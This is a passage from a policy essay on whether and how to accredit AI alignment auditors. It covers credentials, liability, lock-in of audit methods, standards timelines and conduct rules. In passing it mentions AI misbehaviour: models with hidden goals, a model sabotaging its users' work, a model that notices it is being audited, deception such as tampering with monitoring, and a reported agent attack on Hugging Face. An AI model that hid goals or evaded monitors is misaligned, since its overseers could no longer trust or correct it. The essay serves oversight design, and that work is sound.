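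Clients would also need to recognise a good credential, or they would learn little from accreditation. For *Going pro?*, a report from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance, model evaluation, standards or training. Nearly all thought accreditation or certification would be useful, partly because it would help good practitioners show clients their quality. But Groves and colleagues warn that it is "not a silver bullet". One interviewee with a stake in certification said that some credentials "just look nice" while others imply real ability, and that it is hard to tell them apart.

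Several private bodies, including BABL AI and ForHumanity, already train and certify AI auditors. Faveri and colleagues expect more and worry that the certifiers will compete by making their credentials cheaper and faster to earn. This would be a lemons market in credentials. A single accreditor with government backing would end that competition, though it would still need a good exam.

### A credential that someone can take away

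An auditor who hides a conflict of interest today may lose one client, whereas an accredited auditor could lose the credential and, with it, every client who requires one. Accreditation can also require auditors to follow a code of conduct and disclose financial ties, and it can give outsiders somewhere to complain.

Brundage and colleagues propose that organisations in AI evaluation set up a tiered accreditation programme. The basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and people could then earn endorsements in specialities such as alignment, cybersecurity or biosecurity. An organisation could gain accreditation based on its credentialed staff and its quality management system. People without the credential could still do limited parts of an audit, such as technical analysis, which would help to train newcomers. The programme could also offer academic researchers the extra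 training they need to take part.

They also want policymakers to create a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The new body would write standards, subject to final government approval, and inspect auditors' work. It could fine auditors, refer serious cases for enforcement and revoke accreditation. It would have several sources of funding and many board members from outside the AI and audit industries, and more than one government would be able to appoint and remove board members. This is meant to make the body harder for companies or a single government to control.

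Inspection matters more here than complaints, because a developer with a favourable report has no reason to complain and the public can't see enough of the work to know that something is wrong. California's register will let the state remove auditors for misconduct, but mainly after someone reports it. An inspector could choose an audit at random and read the file. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. They want researchers to measure how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, which would show how much a result depends on who did the audit.

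Desai describes two problems that a code of conduct could address. In one, a firm reviews controls that it helped to design. In the other, an evaluator finds a serious vulnerability and the developer tries to narrow the audit's scope to exclude it. Any auditor can refuse, but refusing is easier when agreeing would mean losing the right to practise. Brundage and colleagues would also bar lead auditors from owning shares directly in the company they audit. They suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, which improved results in a study of financial auditing.

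A disciplinary body can judge honesty and effort much more easily than skill. Suppose two auditors both report that a model is sound, and a year later it turns out to have been sabotaging its users' work. One never opened the worst transcripts, while the other read all of them and used every available test. The body can punish the first for carelessness, but it can't say whether the second was incompetent or unlucky unless it knows what a competent auditor would have found.

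Repeating an audit doesn't show whether it found the truth. Two auditors who use the same automated investigator would probably get similar scores and miss the same things, yet their agreement would look like a sign of quality. Inspectors who can't measure whether an audit found the truth may end up checking its paperwork. Groves and colleagues heard this complaint about ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. A company can meet some of its criteria with very little work or a great deal, and one interviewee described the gap between the two as very wide.

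Losing a credential also matters only to people who need it. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that many people in the field already have plenty of expertise and don't need another certificate. If the most respected evaluators don't apply, the credential may come to mark its holders as beginners, and the accreditor will have no power over the people who do the most important audits. A government could make the credential compulsory, but Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time in organisations dedicated to evaluating the safety of frontier models. Withdrawing accreditation from one large firm might leave a developer unable to find another auditor in time for its yearly audit, and a regulator who knew this would hesitate to do it.

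These are reasons to expect modest results from disciplining auditors, but not to wait for better methods before starting. An auditor who hides shareholdings, invents test results or leaves out of a report what they couldn't examine has committed misconduct, whichever theory of alignment is correct.

### What a court or an insurer could do with it

A recognised standard could also help a court decide whether someone was careless. In the United States, a person suing for negligence usually has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it, and thereby caused actual damage. The standard of care for most people is what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances, while for a professional it is usually the skill and care that competent members of the profession ordinarily use.

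Alignment auditors don't yet have an agreed ordinary practice. If someone sued one today, each side could bring an expert with a different view of what a careful auditor does. One might insist on examining the model's internal activity, while the other might consider behavioural tests sufficient. A published standard would give the court a starting point for judging the auditor's work. Auditors could defend themselves by showing that they had followed it, and would have to explain any required step they had skipped.

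In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) make the broader legal argument that governments should require AI audits by professionals who follow established standards under government oversight, much as in financial auditing. They argue that the lack of universally accepted standards weakens current audits.

Accreditation could also help a developer whose model causes harm, because the developer could cite an accredited auditor's report as evidence that it took reasonable care. California's SB 813 already allows a court to consider an audit done to an identified standard, though the audit doesn't settle the case. Businesses that buy AI want similar protection. An interviewee who works in model evaluation told Groves and colleagues that the main job of assurance is to reassure companies that "their liability will be fine".

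A court probably wouldn't give much weight to a credential without validated methods behind it. American courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care, but they don't have to accept it as enough. In the classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two barges sank in a storm because the tugs towing them had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but the federal appeals court still held the tug company liable, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an available precaution. Courts tend to defer more to the customs of established professions such as medicine, but alignment auditing isn't yet one of these. An accredited alignment auditor who used a weak method when a better one was available could still lose in court.

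The other reason comes from the rules on expert evidence. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert witness to be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, and separately requires the testimony to be the product of reliable principles and methods. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges ask, among other things, whether anyone has tested the method and how often it produces errors. A credential helps an auditor qualify as an expert, but it doesn't show how often the auditor's methods produce errors, which a competent opposing lawyer would ask about.

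A claimant could also weaken the defence by quoting the caveats that Anthropic and OpenAI publish with their test results to argue that the company knew how little a favourable audit proved. The credential would be more persuasive about the auditor's conduct, such as whether it was independent, kept proper records and described the audit's scope honestly.

Lawsuits may do little to discipline auditors. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue an accounting firm for ordinary negligence over a balance sheet the firm had certified for its client. Many American courts still limit who can bring such a claim, though the rules differ between states. A third party harmed by a misaligned model could therefore find it hard to sue the auditor who approved it, which makes discipline by an oversight body more useful.

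Auditors worry about lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer might sue over an honest report that damaged its share price, and that auditors have far less money than the companies they examine. Auditors might then refuse to audit the most dangerous systems. The proposed remedy is a safe harbour, meaning limited legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow best practice. Accreditation would be a convenient way to show that an auditor qualifies, but if the accreditation standard is poor, the safe harbour will protect poor audits. Brundage and colleagues are also wary of shielding developers from liability because they had an audit. They argue that giving developers broad protection in return for a shallow audit by unqualified people would leave almost everyone worse off.

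Insurers could use credentials without waiting for a court. Some have started to exclude AI harms from their policies, while others sell dedicated cover for them, and both need to distinguish safer clients from riskier ones. An insurer might offer better terms to a company with an accredited auditor, as it might to the owner of a building with an approved sprinkler system. But alignment audits lack the long record that lets insurers estimate losses in buildings with sprinklers. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to be most useful for the operational risks of using AI and less useful for the fundamentally uncertain risks of developing frontier models. The risk of a hidden goal in a new model is closer to the second kind.

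Products for the operational risks already exist. Desai cites a joint offering from AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. It combines an established type of audit of a company's controls with technical tests of AI agents, which assessors repeat every quarter. Governments could also act early by requiring audits by accredited firms before they buy AI for health care or defence, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. Officials can easily check whether a firm is accredited, but if accreditation is a weak sign of skill, the requirement will mostly create work for accredited firms.

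### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Akerlof's car buyers want good cars but can't identify them, whereas a developer that needs an auditor may not want a good audit. A careful audit can delay a release, embarrass the company and give evidence to people who later sue it, while a lenient one satisfies the same legal duty. In the invented market above, a developer like this would look for the most lenient firm that met the standard, rather than offer an average price and hope for an average audit. A $1 million minimum would become the normal price of an audit, and firms that did more would still lose business.

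Some developers want to find problems, because a misaligned model could also harm them, but an accreditation scheme has to work for developers that don't. Brundage and colleagues warn that when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they assess, audits can become rubber stamps. Illinois has banned payment that depends on the result, but this deals only with the crudest form of the conflict. An auditor that writes an unwelcome report may still lose the next contract. In alignment work, it may also lose access to the developer's next model, which an evaluator needs to stay competent.

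The small number of clients makes this worse. In other fields, rules often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as a threat to the firm's independence. A firm that audited all six signatories of the accord, and nobody else, for equal fees would get nearly 17% from each, which is above both limits. Brundage and colleagues think that frontier AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors should also do other work.

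A credential alone changes none of this, because the developer still chooses among the accredited firms and pays the one it chooses. But accreditation could be part of a solution. If a regulator or an insurer assigned auditors to developers, it would need a list of competent firms, which an accreditor could supply. The money for audits could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers or a levy on the industry. Insurers look promising because they lose money if an audit understates a risk, although this depends on whether they are willing to cover the risk.

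Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of these arrangements yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work. They wanted to see progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Stan reports that the six companies have until the same day to hire their own auditors.

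## The case for waiting until the methods mature

In 2025 the British government considered how to raise the quality of AI assurance and decided not to set up a regulated profession straight away. AI assurance is broader than alignment auditing and covers any work that measures and communicates how trustworthy an AI system is, including tests of hiring software for bias. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers credentials for individual practitioners, the processes they use and the firms that employ them, and finds problems with all three.

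The government thought that immediately creating a regulated industry body and a professional standard for practitioners "may be premature", because nobody had settled what the profession would cover or which skills it needed. Certifying a process, such as a bias audit or a performance test, could imply a consensus that didn't exist, because best practice was still emerging. It would also make it harder for firms to update their methods as practice improved, because certification is static. There were too few standards to accredit firms against, and their services varied too much for one set of requirements.

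The objection to certifying processes is stronger for alignment audits than for most AI assurance. The practitioners Groves and colleagues interviewed described many methods for older, predictive systems as reasonably well established, but said generative AI had developed faster than the methods for testing it. Someone certifying a test for hidden goals would first have to decide what counts as a goal, while someone certifying a test for bias in hiring can at least start from a legal definition of discrimination.

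But the government considered a profession with certified or registered members the most promising route in the near term, and suggested starting with AI auditors because auditing was more mature than other kinds of assurance. It wanted a code of ethics and a description of the necessary skills to come first.

### What Britain has done since

The consortium meant to prepare this groundwork started in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the British professional body for IT, leads it. The other founders include the national accreditation service, the national standards body and the Ada Lovelace Institute, but none that specialises in alignment. In its first year the consortium is to produce a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, a skills framework and a list of the information assurers need from clients. It has not yet decided whether the profession should eventually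 rely on certification or registration.

Work on the code and the skills framework was still under way in late September, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026), an event announcement from the trade association that leads the consortium's industry advisory group. The consortium isn't late, since it has until about June 2027 to finish, but a year after the roadmap Britain still had no agreed list of the skills a credential would test. This supports the government's view that the groundwork was missing, and it also shows that groundwork can take a long time.

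Britain has also opened a Centre for AI Measurement, led by the National Physical Laboratory, which is responsible for the country's measurement standards. techUK argues that assurance claims are hard to verify or compare without common benchmarks and metrics. For alignment audits, measurement may matter more than the code of ethics, since an accreditor can't tell whether a newer method is better without measuring how well each one works.

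### Few audits follow an established standard

Research on AI audits suggests there is little consensus on how to do them. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits of how an AI system's parts work together, or how the system interacts with its users, its surroundings or other AI systems. Fewer than 5% of the 58 (at most two) refer to an established standard or certification. Almost two thirds propose or discuss an audit method instead of applying an existing one. Together they contain more than 28 approaches and assess 33 qualities, from robustness to fairness. More than half don't specify who the auditor is.

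The review is only indirect evidence about alignment. Its searches ended in November 2024, more than a third of the documents concern health care, and fewer than 30% cover general-purpose, generative or multimodal systems. It also left out the standards of two large bodies, ISO and IEEE. An accreditor that looked only at recent audits of frontier models might find more agreement, because a few organisations do most of that work and borrow from one another.

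The lack of standards could also be a cause of the disagreement. Davis and colleagues suggest that documents leave the auditor's role vague because AI auditing has no enforceable standards. In aerospace, by contrast, external auditors complete prescribed training and work to a common standard. If researchers won't agree until someone writes a standard, waiting for them to agree could delay it indefinitely. The risk of writing a standard before they agree is that a committee picks one of 28 approaches and others mistake its choice for a scientific result.

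### How a credential could entrench a method

If an accreditor adopted an automated audit like Anthropic's as its standard, it would need to write an exam and decide which answers were correct. Candidates would learn how to write the approved kind of scenario and which scores to investigate further. But one interviewee told Groves and colleagues that the practices for evaluating AI agents are "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models. If that is even roughly right, an auditor trained on chatbots would have needed a largely new syllabus within a few years.

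Audit firms would then buy software for the standard method, write manuals for it and train their staff. Changing the method would waste some of this spending, and firms might have to pay for approval again. The UK government cites a 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. The survey found that certification took six months to a year on average and that many firms opted out because of the cost. If audit firms faced a similar process each time they improved their method, they would have a good reason to keep the old one.

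Other people would come to rely on the method too. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports that investors ask for assurance evidence before investing, insurers consider it when deciding what to cover, and some buyers are starting to write AI governance into their contracts. If a contract or policy names a method, an auditor can't replace it without the other party's agreement. Courts could also discourage auditors from changing methods, because an auditor who missed something would be safer having followed the published standard than having tried a newer method.

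Developers would also adapt to the tests. A company that knew the scenarios and the scoring could train its model on them, or keep whichever training runs scored best. The model might then behave well in that type of scenario while keeping the bad tendency elsewhere. This is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. It can happen with any well-known test, but auditors who are free to change their tests can respond faster. An accreditor could slow this adaptation by keeping scenarios secret and replacing them often, as exam boards do with their questions.

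Accredited auditors would have an interest in opposing any better method proposed later, and the voting rules for standards might help them. At the International Organization for Standardization, a draft needs the support of two thirds of the participating members who vote, and it fails if more than a quarter of all votes are negative. The members are national standards bodies, so auditors would have to persuade some of them to vote against a revision, but wouldn't need to persuade a majority.

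Early accreditation would also hurt researchers with new methods. Someone who wanted to detect hidden goals from a network's internal activity would need access to frontier models to show that the technique worked. A developer has little reason to give scarce access to a person whose results don't count towards its audit. Without access, the researcher can't validate the method, so the accreditor has no reason to approve it.

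Nobody has observed this whole sequence in alignment auditing. An accreditor could prevent some of it with an exam that tests whether candidates can design a sound experiment, read a transcript and admit what they don't know, because a new method would make little of that exam obsolete. But such an exam is harder to write and mark than one about a fixed procedure, so accreditors will be tempted to test the procedure instead.

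### Whether lock-in is real

Economists call the general problem technological lock-in. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the historian Paul David argued that the keyboard survived because typists' skills had to match the machines, because a system became cheaper to use as it spread, and because retraining was costly. All three reasons could apply to auditors, whose skills also have to match their tools and their clients' expectations.

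W. Brian Arthur gave a mathematical version in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In Arthur's model, people arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies. Each person has a natural preference but also gains from choosing what others already use. Applied to audits, a firm might prefer a new method by Δ points, while each existing user of a method makes it worth r points more, because there are more trained staff to hire and more results to compare with. The firm will choose the old method anyway if

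lead of the old method > Δ / r

where the lead is how many more users the old method has. With invented values of Δ = 10 and r = 0.5, a lead of more than 20 firms is enough. After that, even firms that prefer the new method choose the old one, and its lead keeps growing. In the model, the order in which people happen to arrive can decide the winner, which may not be the better technology.

Adding a credential to this model gives the old method a bonus of c points, since some clients will insist on the credential. The lead needed for lock-in then falls to (Δ − c) / r. If the credential is worth 8 points, a lead of more than four firms is enough, and if it is worth more than 10, the old method needs no lead. An early credential could therefore immediately lock in the old method, which might otherwise take years of chance or never happen.

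Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that harmful lock-in is common. Their 1990 paper, *The Fable of the Keys*, found little good evidence that the Dvorak keyboard was better than QWERTY. The best-known study in its favour came from the US Navy, and Dvorak himself seems to have been involved in it. A later test for the US government found no advantage in retraining typists. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they argued that the survival of an old technology is a failure only if people could have known about a better choice and made it at a reasonable cost. When that is true, someone can usually profit by helping people switch. For example, the owner of a better product can offer a discount, a guarantee or free training.

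Liebowitz and Margolis's argument about keyboards is a good reason not to assume that any popular audit method will become permanent, but it applies less well to accredited audits. A typist can find out within weeks whether a keyboard is faster, whereas a developer may never learn whether an audit missed something, and might prefer the audit that misses more. If the law also requires an accredited method, developers can't meet that requirement with a better unaccredited one, even at a discount. Researchers already expect current methods to be replaced, so a government that wrote them into a standard could hardly say later that the problem was unforeseeable. The keyboard argument therefore weakens the case against letting a method spread through the market, but gives much less support to requiring one by law.

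### AI's pace and the pace of standards

Entrenching audit methods does more harm the faster they become outdated, and the models being audited are changing very fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that in METR's latest estimates, models' time horizon on its largely software-based tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

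International standards change much more slowly. ISO reviews each standard at least every five years, though the responsible committee can start a review sooner. An older ISO planning guide allows three years to develop a standard by default, or two on an accelerated track, and committees may finish early.

| Period | Length | Growth in time horizons at METR's current rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated development of a standard | 2 years | About 100-fold |
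| Default development of a standard | 3 years | About 1,000-fold |
| Longest time between reviews | 5 years | About 100,000-fold |

The last column simply applies the growth rate arithmetically and is not a forecast, because growth this fast may not last even two years. Still, it shows that models could change greatly between when a committee starts writing a standard and when it publishes it.

If a better audit method appeared at a random time between two five-year reviews, the next review would be two and a half years away on average. If a revision takes as long as a new standard, the default track would add three years, so the standard would include the method about five and a half years after it appeared. This would take two years if the committee started at once and used the accelerated track.

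METR had to update its own test much faster than that. It published its time-horizon measure in March 2025, and the November 2026 version includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That twenty-month gap is shorter than ISO's accelerated track. METR could act quickly because it owns the test and didn't need anyone's vote.

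The comparison is weak, however, because time horizons measure what models can do, not how well they can fool an auditor, and an audit method doesn't become useless each time those horizons double. Reading transcripts carefully may remain valuable for years. Audit methods may also improve more slowly than models do. When METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports, so people still have to do much of this work. But if models keep outgrowing the methods, a government that waits for the methods to mature could wait indefinitely.

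### A simple model of when to wait

A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that each year without a credential costs b units of audit quality. Waiting W years then costs

W × b

Accrediting now avoids this loss but risks entrenching a method that is later superseded. If the chance of this is q, the standard takes d years to catch up, and each of those years costs h units, the expected cost is

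q × d × h

Suppose W = 3, b = 1, q = 0.8 and h = 1.25. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured any of them. Waiting then loses 3 units, and accrediting now loses 0.8 × 1.25 × d = d units, where d is the number of years the standard takes to catch up. The two losses are equal at three years. If the standard takes four years, accrediting now loses 4 units and waiting is better. If it takes one year, the loss is 1 unit and accrediting now is better.

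| Assumptions | Cost of waiting | Cost of accrediting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above, d = 4 | 3 | 4 | Wait |
| As above, d = 1 | 3 | 1 | Accredit |
| d = 4, but only a 50% chance that the method is superseded | 3 | 2.5 | Accredit |
| d = 4, but the methods take five years to mature | 5 | 4 | Accredit |
| d = 1, but the credential adds little quality (b = 0.2) | 0.6 | 1 | Wait |

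On ISO's ordinary timetable, with d at about five and a half years, waiting is much better than accrediting now by these numbers. If the accreditor could revise its standard every year, accrediting now would be better. The case for delay is therefore mainly a case against slow standards, and a government could partly address it by choosing a faster accreditor. But a faster accreditor wouldn't help if its exam didn't identify better auditors. The credential would then have little value, and a government would lose almost nothing by waiting, as the last row shows.

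Setting h above b assumes that an outdated credential is worse than none, because it keeps better methods out and may lead people to trust a model too much. Someone who thinks even an outdated exam would exclude the worst auditors should choose a smaller h, which makes early accreditation look better.

### Habits form during the wait too

The best reply to the case for delay is that methods can become entrenched without accreditation. QWERTY became standard without a regulator imposing it, and in Arthur's model a few early users are enough to lock in a technology. The first auditors to work under the White House Accord could likewise set normal practice.

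Some auditing habits are already forming. Research for the UK government found that British assurance firms mostly train AI auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use. Each firm therefore teaches its own methods. By about September 2025, UKAS, the national accreditation service, was close to accrediting seven organisations to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, and twelve more had applications in progress. One of the seven was Schellman, which Desai runs. This work was moving ahead because it resembles existing certification of management systems, but that resemblance is little evidence that it is the best way to find a misaligned model.

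Auditors can also apply ISAE 3000, a general international standard for assurance work, to AI, according to *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) from ICAEW, the English chartered accountants' institute. ICAEW's head of tech policy says it is debatable whether this is enough. An auditor in Illinois who has to follow "generally accepted" standards could easily choose ISAE 3000 if nobody has written anything more specific.

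Practitioners interviewed by Groves and colleagues disagreed about starting with an imperfect standard. Some thought it would create momentum, while others feared that even brief use of a bad standard would make assurance symbolic and damage the profession's credibility. They cited New York City's law on hiring software, which requires auditors to measure bias with a single ratio and ignores whether the software is accurate. Some still thought the law was useful because it got companies used to audits.

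Waiting could also be dangerous if serious incidents happen in the meantime. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that Emma Logan, deputy president of BCS, calls AI assurance "still an emerging field" but wants professional standards soon. Logan cited an incident in July 2026 in which about 700 OpenAI agents worked together to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack is a good argument for better oversight, but it isn't clear that an accredited auditor would have predicted it.

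Informal habits are probably easier to change than an official standard, since an auditor who drops a habit doesn't risk losing a credential. But nobody is responsible for reviewing them. The model can account for bad habits by adding to the expected loss from waiting. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they take two more years to displace after the methods mature, with a loss of 1 unit a year. The expected loss from waiting then rises from 3 units to 4, the same as the loss from accrediting now with a standard that takes four years to catch up.

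This added drawback would be smaller if someone tested the methods during the wait and published the results, giving auditors a reason to change their habits. Britain's new measurement centre could do some of this. But the British roadmap requires a code of ethics and a skills framework before certification, and doesn't require evidence that any audit method works.

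## The middle position: regulate auditors' conduct now and certify methods later

People who want accreditation now and people who want to wait often have different credentials in mind. A government could therefore regulate auditors' conduct now, to address problems such as hidden shareholdings and overstated findings, and certify their methods later, once there is evidence that the methods work. Waiting to certify methods would reduce the risk of making a weak test for hidden goals official.

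A conduct standard covers who may pay auditors, how they protect secrets, what they must disclose and whether they report honestly, while a method standard covers which tests they use or how well those tests must perform. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a rule would still make sense if someone invented a much better method for detecting hidden goals. A rule against owning shares in a client would, but a rule requiring 2,000 conversations with an automated investigator might not.

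*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this position. Under its proposal, a regulator would start by assessing what it can verify today about an independent verification organization (IVO), namely its technical expertise, knowledge of its field and documented quality management. The regulator would then require IVOs to use validated methods as these emerge. Until then, an IVO would have to disclose when no sufficiently reliable method exists for a question. The paper separates skill from validity because an evaluator can apply a method perfectly and still get a wrong answer if the method doesn't measure the right thing.

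These starting requirements cover skill as well as conduct, because they include expertise. Kalkar and colleagues suggest proficiency tests like those in forensic laboratories, with some test cases hidden among an evaluator's ordinary work. But to test whether someone can find an AI model's hidden goals, an examiner needs to know which cases are realistic, and that depends partly on the unsettled science. A version of the middle position that regulated only conduct would require auditors to disclose their qualifications and leave clients to judge whether those qualifications are adequate.

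The rough calculation in the previous section shows what the compromise might gain. There, waiting three years lost 3 units of audit quality, and accrediting now lost 4 if the standard took four years to catch up. Suppose conduct rules alone provide 40% of the benefit of a full credential. Waiting with those rules in place then loses

3 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.8 units

and doesn't entrench any method. Full accreditation would still be better if the accreditor could update its standard within a year, because it would then lose only 1 unit. The 40% is invented, and someone who thinks that most bad audits come from weak methods, not bad behaviour, should choose a much lower figure.

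### Standards that evaluators have written for themselves

Some evaluators have already agreed on conduct standards without agreeing on methods. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators founded and chaired by the non-profit Transluce, published AEF-1 in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page calls AEF-1 a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR and the research organisation RAND among the forum's other founding members, and reports that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1.

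AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about methods, as Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* Evaluators need at least open-ended access to question the model, enough time and computing power to explore, and control over what they test and how they present the results. Payment may not depend on the findings, and people who own shares in the company directly, or whose immediate family does, should not take part. An evaluator who studies a network's internal activity and one who only reads transcripts could both comply.

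The AI Evaluator Forum followed this with an open letter in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside the companies. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would exclude evaluators that a frontier company owns or governs, or that have other significant business with one. It would also have evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their methods, findings and the access they had. That month Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving evaluators "employee-like" privileges, but Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing the findings already threaten the evaluators' independence. A rule on editorial control would be useful immediately, whatever methods evaluators use.

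Voluntary standards can leave gaps that suit the people who write them. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could be considering a much better-paid job at the company while writing the report. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose whether a competitor of the company under evaluation owns them, but it doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. It also lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A regulator could close most of these gaps with waiting periods and wider disclosure.

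The fear of losing future access, which Bak-Coleman also raises, is harder to address, because no rule for auditors can make a developer invite its critics back. In a study of twelve African evaluation projects, Adan and colleagues similarly found that evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the computing power, funding or model access had at most partial independence. Conduct rules would therefore have to bind developers too. Kalkar and colleagues go further and propose that a separate fund, financed by the companies, choose and pay the auditors.

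### One auditor in a conduct-only scheme

A firm of ten researchers might want to audit a frontier model for hidden goals. The scheme described here combines proposals from several papers. No government runs exactly this scheme, but California's register under AB 1405 will share some of its features.

When an auditing firm applies, the regulator reviews its conduct but not whether its tests find hidden goals. It asks who owns and funds the firm, how much of its income comes from each client, and which AI companies its staff have worked for, hold shares in or are negotiating with. It checks the firm's security, because the staff will see trade secrets, and checks that its standard contract doesn't let clients suppress findings. A small firm can show its quality management with detailed protocols and signed declarations instead of a compliance department.

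One founder left the developer six months ago and still owns shares in it. Brundage and colleagues would not let the founder lead the audit, but because so many experts hold such shares, they might allow a narrow technical role with full disclosure. AEF-1 would bar the founder from the audit entirely. A regulator can choose between these rules without knowing how to detect deception.

Before testing starts, the firm files a plan listing the question, the model version, the proposed methods and the evidence it needs. It must record and justify later changes, so it can't quietly drop a test that gave an awkward result. It then runs 500 automated conversations over three weeks and finds no sign of a hidden goal.

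The firm must not report that the model has no hidden goals. It must describe the 500 conversations and disclose what is known about the method's reliability. It might disclose, for example, that the method found the planted goal in six out of ten test models but that nobody has tried it on a model that suspects an audit. If nobody has tested the method, the firm must state this beside the conclusion, not in an appendix. The rule has to apply to every auditor, because a firm that was the only one to admit this would lose clients to less candid competitors.

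The report also lists any access that the developer refused. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) would add two disclosures. Auditors would report serious failures even if the developer fixed them before release, since a repaired model may still come from a bad process. They would also publish their confidentiality agreements, so that readers know what an auditor may not discuss. Some details can stay secret. UK AISI describes guidance from its Canadian counterpart that favours maximum transparency but lets evaluators withhold material that could help attackers or contaminate later tests.

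Kalkar and colleagues would have inspectors review the files of completed audits, choosing a mixture of random audits, high-stakes audits and audits that drew credible complaints. A firm that left out a minor disclosure would get a deadline to correct it. If the evidence didn't support a conclusion, the firm would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. Serious or repeated failures would stop it from taking new work and lead to a review of its credential. The firm could lose the credential for inventing results, leaking secrets or hiding a developer's job offer.

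An auditing firm would keep its credential if a model it had audited later turned out to have a hidden goal, as long as its report had been honest about what the tests could miss. The reason for this rule, which may seem too lenient, is that the regulator can't yet tell whether a firm missed the goal through incompetence or bad luck.

Regulators cannot fully separate conduct from method, because an inspector needs some view of a method to decide whether a conclusion claims more than the method supports. They can limit this problem by comparing a firm's claims with its own test results. A firm that calls a method reliable after it missed four of ten planted goals has misreported the method's reliability, even if no better method exists.

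### Keeping later standards easy to change

Once there is good evidence about methods, someone will have to turn it into standards, which could become outdated. Manheim and colleagues consider fixed standards for AI audits harmful because such standards multiply, contradict one another and soon stop fitting the technology. In early 2023, for instance, programmers built AutoGPT, which used copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans, a use that earlier audits of the model had not tested.

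Their alternative is a permanent audit standards board. In American accounting, the Financial Accounting Standards Board issues guidance when new questions arise, and the workplace-safety regulator writes letters explaining how its rules apply to new cases. An AI board would similarly keep its principles fairly stable and revise the guidance on applying them. For alignment audits, a principle might be that auditors must consider whether the model recognised the test. The guidance would explain how to do this with current models, and the board could replace that guidance in weeks.

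The board would include practising auditors and make these decisions itself, while involving developers, regulators and the public. A new capability, a new use of AI or an auditor's question could prompt a revision. Manheim and colleagues prefer an independent board over direct government regulation because it could act faster. However, its guidance would not be law, so auditors would have to follow it only if a regulator or a contract required them to. Broad principles also leave room for lenient readings, and Brundage and colleagues warn that overly flexible standards let developers shop for a favourable opinion.

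Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) instead grade how much an audit's conclusion can support. The table summarises their January 2026 estimates. The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depended on large investments starting soon.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks, mostly through an API | Abilities that need skilled prompting; any deliberate concealment by the company | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
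| AAL-2 | Months, with internal documents, samples of logs and staff interviews | Long-running concealment; problems in areas they did not sample | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | Highly sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
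| AAL-4 | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody had foreseen | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

A level gives an auditor a standard way to report a modest result. After an AAL-1 audit, the auditor might conclude only that three weeks of testing through an API found no evidence of a particular danger. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, but they don't otherwise specify who should need which level. They want an oversight body to define the levels more precisely, and they want the thresholds to change as evidence accumulates.

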